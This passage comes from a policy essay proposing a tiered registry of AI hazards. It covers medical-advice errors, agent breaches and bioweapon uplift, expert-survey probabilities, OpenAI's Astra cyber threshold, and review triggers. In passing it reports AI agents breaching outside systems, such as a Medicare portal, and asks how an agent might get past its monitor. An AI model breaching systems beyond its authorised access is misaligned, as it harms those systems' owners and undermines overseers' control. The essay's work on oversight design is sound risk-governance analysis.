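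The last rule uses experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about these three hazards, so the figures have to come from the broader categories that contain them.

| Hazard | Cases × severity | Confirmed events only | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | First, on an invented count | Listed if someone proves a case | Third (12.8% for false information) |
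| Agent breaches an outside system | Second | Listed | Second (about 17% for misalignment) |
| AI help with a biological weapon | Third, with a score of zero | Left out | First (21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks) |

Even the last column depends on how someone classifies the hazards. An agent's breach could also belong under dangerous capabilities, which the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and it would then rank first by half a percentage point. Saeri and colleagues note that AI help with a biological weapon plausibly fits both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If both hazards were classified under dangerous capabilities, they would tie.

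Each rule is misleading when used alone. The count leaves out the biological weapon, the catalogue may leave out millions of patients, and the experts' probabilities give little weight to harm that is common but never catastrophic.

### Proposals so far

Current proposals would produce material for a ranked registry, but not the registry itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines a law with five elements: a requirement that companies assess the risks of the models they release, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace of development. He also welcomes a hotline between the US and China for reporting AI incidents.

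The incident reports that British officials are considering would add more evidence. The MIT AI Risk Repository is the closest to a registry in form, and the 272 experts ranked its categories once. None of these is a maintained ranking. The design below is therefore an inference from how earlier lists succeeded and failed, and none of these organisations has proposed it.

### Separate tracks for recorded and unprecedented harms

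The registry should list recorded harms separately from unprecedented ones. For recorded harms, each entry would give the number of cases, the estimated reporting rate and, where possible, the number of uses, so that readers could tell whether a product has more cases because it is more dangerous or because it is used more. For unprecedented harms, experts would describe how the harm could occur, which steps models can already perform, and what would make it more likely.

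Ranking recorded harms separately from estimated ones keeps biological weapons from coming last just because no incidents have been recorded, and it keeps a guess about extinction from pushing injuries to patients off the list. It doesn't settle how to divide resources between the two rankings. A laboratory could at least publish the share of its testing hours that went to each, so that outsiders could argue about the split.

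Some events belong in both. The Medicare breach had minor direct effects, so it would be a small entry among recorded harms. It is also evidence about what a more capable agent might do to a hospital or a power company, so the entry for unprecedented harms should cite it. OpenAI's list shows why this link matters. The company classed long-range autonomy as a research topic in April 2025, and a little over a year later one of its agents had breached a government portal, though the damage was far less than the framework is meant to prevent.

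### Tiers tied to actions

Within each track, the registry should sort hazards into tiers based on what people should do about them, as SSVC does for software flaws. Four tiers might be enough.

| Tier | Which hazards belong there | What the laboratory does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Someone can explain how the harm could happen, but there is no confirmed case and no model seems close to causing it | Reviews the evidence at the next edition | Nothing yet |
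| Measure | Many people are exposed, but nobody knows how often they are harmed | Pays for an independent study of the rate | Requires reports |
| Fix | Somebody has confirmed the harm, and its cause is within the laboratory's control | Repairs the cause by a deadline and looks for earlier cases | Inspects the repair |
| Restrict | Testers can't rule out that a model could contribute to mass deaths | Limits access until outside reviewers accept the safeguards | Examines the evidence before release |

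Medical advice would go into Measure and agent breaches into Fix. AI help with a biological weapon would go into Restrict for the most capable models and into Watch for weak ones. Nobody has to decide how many harmed patients would be as bad as one biological attack, and different teams can start on all three harms at once.

The registry's staff could answer questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as whether a harm has been confirmed, and each laboratory could answer questions about its own models. CISA divides the work with federal agencies in a similar way.

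The Restrict tier depends on what testers can't rule out, so it will sometimes hold back a harmless model. OpenAI already applies this standard. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of results, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to *Path to Astra*. Waiting for proof would have delayed the response by more than three weeks. One case doesn't show how often such caution proves unnecessary, so the registry should record false alarms too.

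### Places for harms without data

Some harms are hard to count even when they are common. The registry should reserve perhaps two in ten places in the Measure tier for them, the share of its list that OWASP fills by survey. A panel could choose these entries after reading a standard summary of each candidate, as in the Carnegie Mellon method.

A reserved place should come with a plan to collect data, and it should lapse after two editions unless the panel votes to renew it. Otherwise a hazard that was fashionable in 2026 could keep its place for years without anyone learning more about it. The panel needs the option to renew because good data may never be available for some harms, likely including people's gradual loss of critical judgement.

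### Votes, intervals and interests

The registry should publish how many panel members voted for each tier, including the votes on candidates that narrowly missed a place. It should also give intervals with its estimates, so that readers can see when to put little trust in the order. For instance, the 95% interval for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps considerably with the one for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%).

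The intervals are another reason not to tie an action to a single cut-off. Saeri and colleagues describe their 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. A company should not have to withdraw a product because an average rose from 9.8% to 10.1%.

Panel members should declare who pays them. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a good model. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and the individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with its staff. OpenAI's arrangement with four outside organisations also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to headings in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

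Such strict rules would exclude almost everyone who knows the newest models well, because most of those people work for the companies that build them. It would be better to let them vote and publish the results separately for company staff, academics and others. If company staff consistently put a hazard in a lower tier than everyone else, readers can ask why.

Reporting the votes of frontier AI company employees separately conflicts with the anonymity that encourages experts to be frank. The survey of 272 experts reported its results only in aggregate, and just nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company. A separate average for nine people could reveal what some of them think, so the registry would need a larger group before it split the votes by employer.

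### Checking the registry against events

Each edition of the registry should stay available unchanged, with a statement of what its makers expect to happen. A year later, an independent team could compare the tiers and the rejected candidates with the harm that followed.

Checking whether the listed hazards later caused harm can be a misleading test of the list, because people act on it. Suppose the Fix tier has ten hazards and laboratories repair eight of them. If only the two unrepaired hazards cause new harm, the tier's hit rate is 20%, which looks like a poor forecast even though the tier may have prevented eight problems. The team should therefore record which hazards were repaired and judge the forecast mainly on the others. This comparison is still imperfect, because laboratories may choose to repair the hazards they consider worst.

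Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against a record, but forecasts of the steps towards catastrophe are easier to check. In January 2026 a panel could have estimated the chance that some model would reach OpenAI's critical cyber threshold by the end of the year. Astra would have settled the question by September. Experts who do well on many such questions deserve more trust on questions that no record can settle, though people who are good at forecasting capabilities may not be good at forecasting deaths.

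Laboratories already do some of this for their own plans. Anthropic requires each of its Risk Reports to discuss changes in its safeguards since the previous report, and says it will openly grade its own progress on its safety goals, though grades from an outside team would be more convincing.

### Why a yearly list is too slow

ECRI publishes its top ten once a year, which would leave the evidence on some AI hazards badly out of date. METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

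Growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

If the best model can do three-hour tasks when a panel votes, its successors could do 30-hour tasks by the next edition. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown almost fourfold even in the seven months between the 272 experts' last ratings and the publication of the results.

A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make AI ten times as dangerous. METR bases its time-horizon estimate mostly on software tasks, so the estimate is directly relevant to agents that break into computer systems and much less relevant to chatbots that give medical advice. The harm from bad advice depends on how accurate the answers are and how many patients rely on them. Reviewing the registry's entry on medical advice once a year might be enough.

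Laboratories have revised their policies at very different speeds. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024, about seven to nine months apart. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions between February and May 2026, and a fifth took effect in July. Several of these made small changes, such as defining the threshold for automated AI research more clearly, but the May version revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

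Re-ranking every hazard in a registry each quarter would probably produce newer but worse assessments. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The company once finished three days late because its staff were improving the tests, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

It would be better to keep a full review once a year and reopen single entries when something important happens. Five kinds of event seem worth including:

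- Someone confirms a harm that the registry had listed as unprecedented or had not listed at all.
- A developer concludes that a model has crossed a threshold for severe risk, or can't rule it out.
- A developer starts using a model that is much more capable than any the panel considered.
- Attackers or testers defeat a safeguard that had kept a hazard in a lower tier.
- The number of people exposed to a hazard grows tenfold.

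The third adapts Anthropic's policy, which gives the company 30 days to publish a risk analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The registry could use the same deadline for all five. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about a fifth in 30 days.

Events in the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of how this would have worked. A list published that January would have stayed the same until the following January. But under the event rules, OpenAI's 7 August announcement about Astra would have reopened the cyber entry, with a decision due by 6 September.

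OpenAI moved faster than that. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that immediately after the Hugging Face breach, the company paused research runs in which its models could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 18 August it had also paused some training for two weeks and promised to revise its framework. But in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The registry's decisions would probably have come too late to guide OpenAI, but in time to warn other laboratories with similar models.

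Rules that trigger a review after an event work only if someone reports the event promptly, which did not happen with the Medicare breach. Without a duty to report, a company could delay a review by keeping quiet.

### Objections

Tiers and intervals avoid much of the false precision that critics could see in any ranking of such uncertain risks, especially if the registry lists the hazards within a tier alphabetically. A journalist could still use the published votes to rebuild the numbered list that the makers had avoided. Publishing the votes seems worthwhile anyway, because without them nobody could tell a unanimous decision from a narrow one.

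Lobbying over the categories is harder to prevent. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that company frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU, so a category that companies leave out of their policies may also be missing from the law. A developer that has strong safeguards against biological weapons but unreliable agents would benefit if the registry put weapons in the top tier and split agent failures into five small entries. Governments also have preferences about categories. The White House, for example, told NIST to remove misinformation from its framework.

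The registry's makers could publish how merging or splitting the main entries changes the tiers, and give a reason whenever they drop an entry. This would make successful lobbying easier to see, though it wouldn't prevent lobbying. An independent organisation could also keep a full copy of the registry with the original entry names, in case a government removed an entry.

A list can also draw attention away from harms that aren't on it. Reserved places help only with harms somebody has already thought of. Laboratories could spend part of their testing time, say a fifth, on open-ended searches that ignore the registry. If those searches found as many serious problems per hour as the tests of listed hazards, the list would be missing a great deal, and laboratories should spend a larger share of their time on open-ended searches.

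A public entry on biological weapons might help an attacker by showing which step AI makes easier. Anthropic removes some details from its Risk Reports for public safety, discloses that it has done so and tries to give a brief reason. The registry could similarly publish the tier and the votes but show the technical evidence only to vetted reviewers. Other readers would then have to trust those reviewers, so the rules on declared interests would matter most for these entries.

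The best-supported objection is that companies will comply with the list instead of thinking for themselves, as some do with the OWASP Top 10. If a regulator required action on every entry in the registry, a laboratory could comply and still ignore an unlisted danger its own staff had noticed.

The registry is best used to choose which questions a laboratory must answer, but not to judge whether the answers are good enough. Anthropic has moved in this direction. It now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that a danger is under control, in place of a fixed set of safety levels. The company admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge the arguments. For example, if an agent can reach outside systems, a checklist would record whether the laboratory monitors it, but a reviewer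 could ask what happened the last time somebody tried to get past the monitor.
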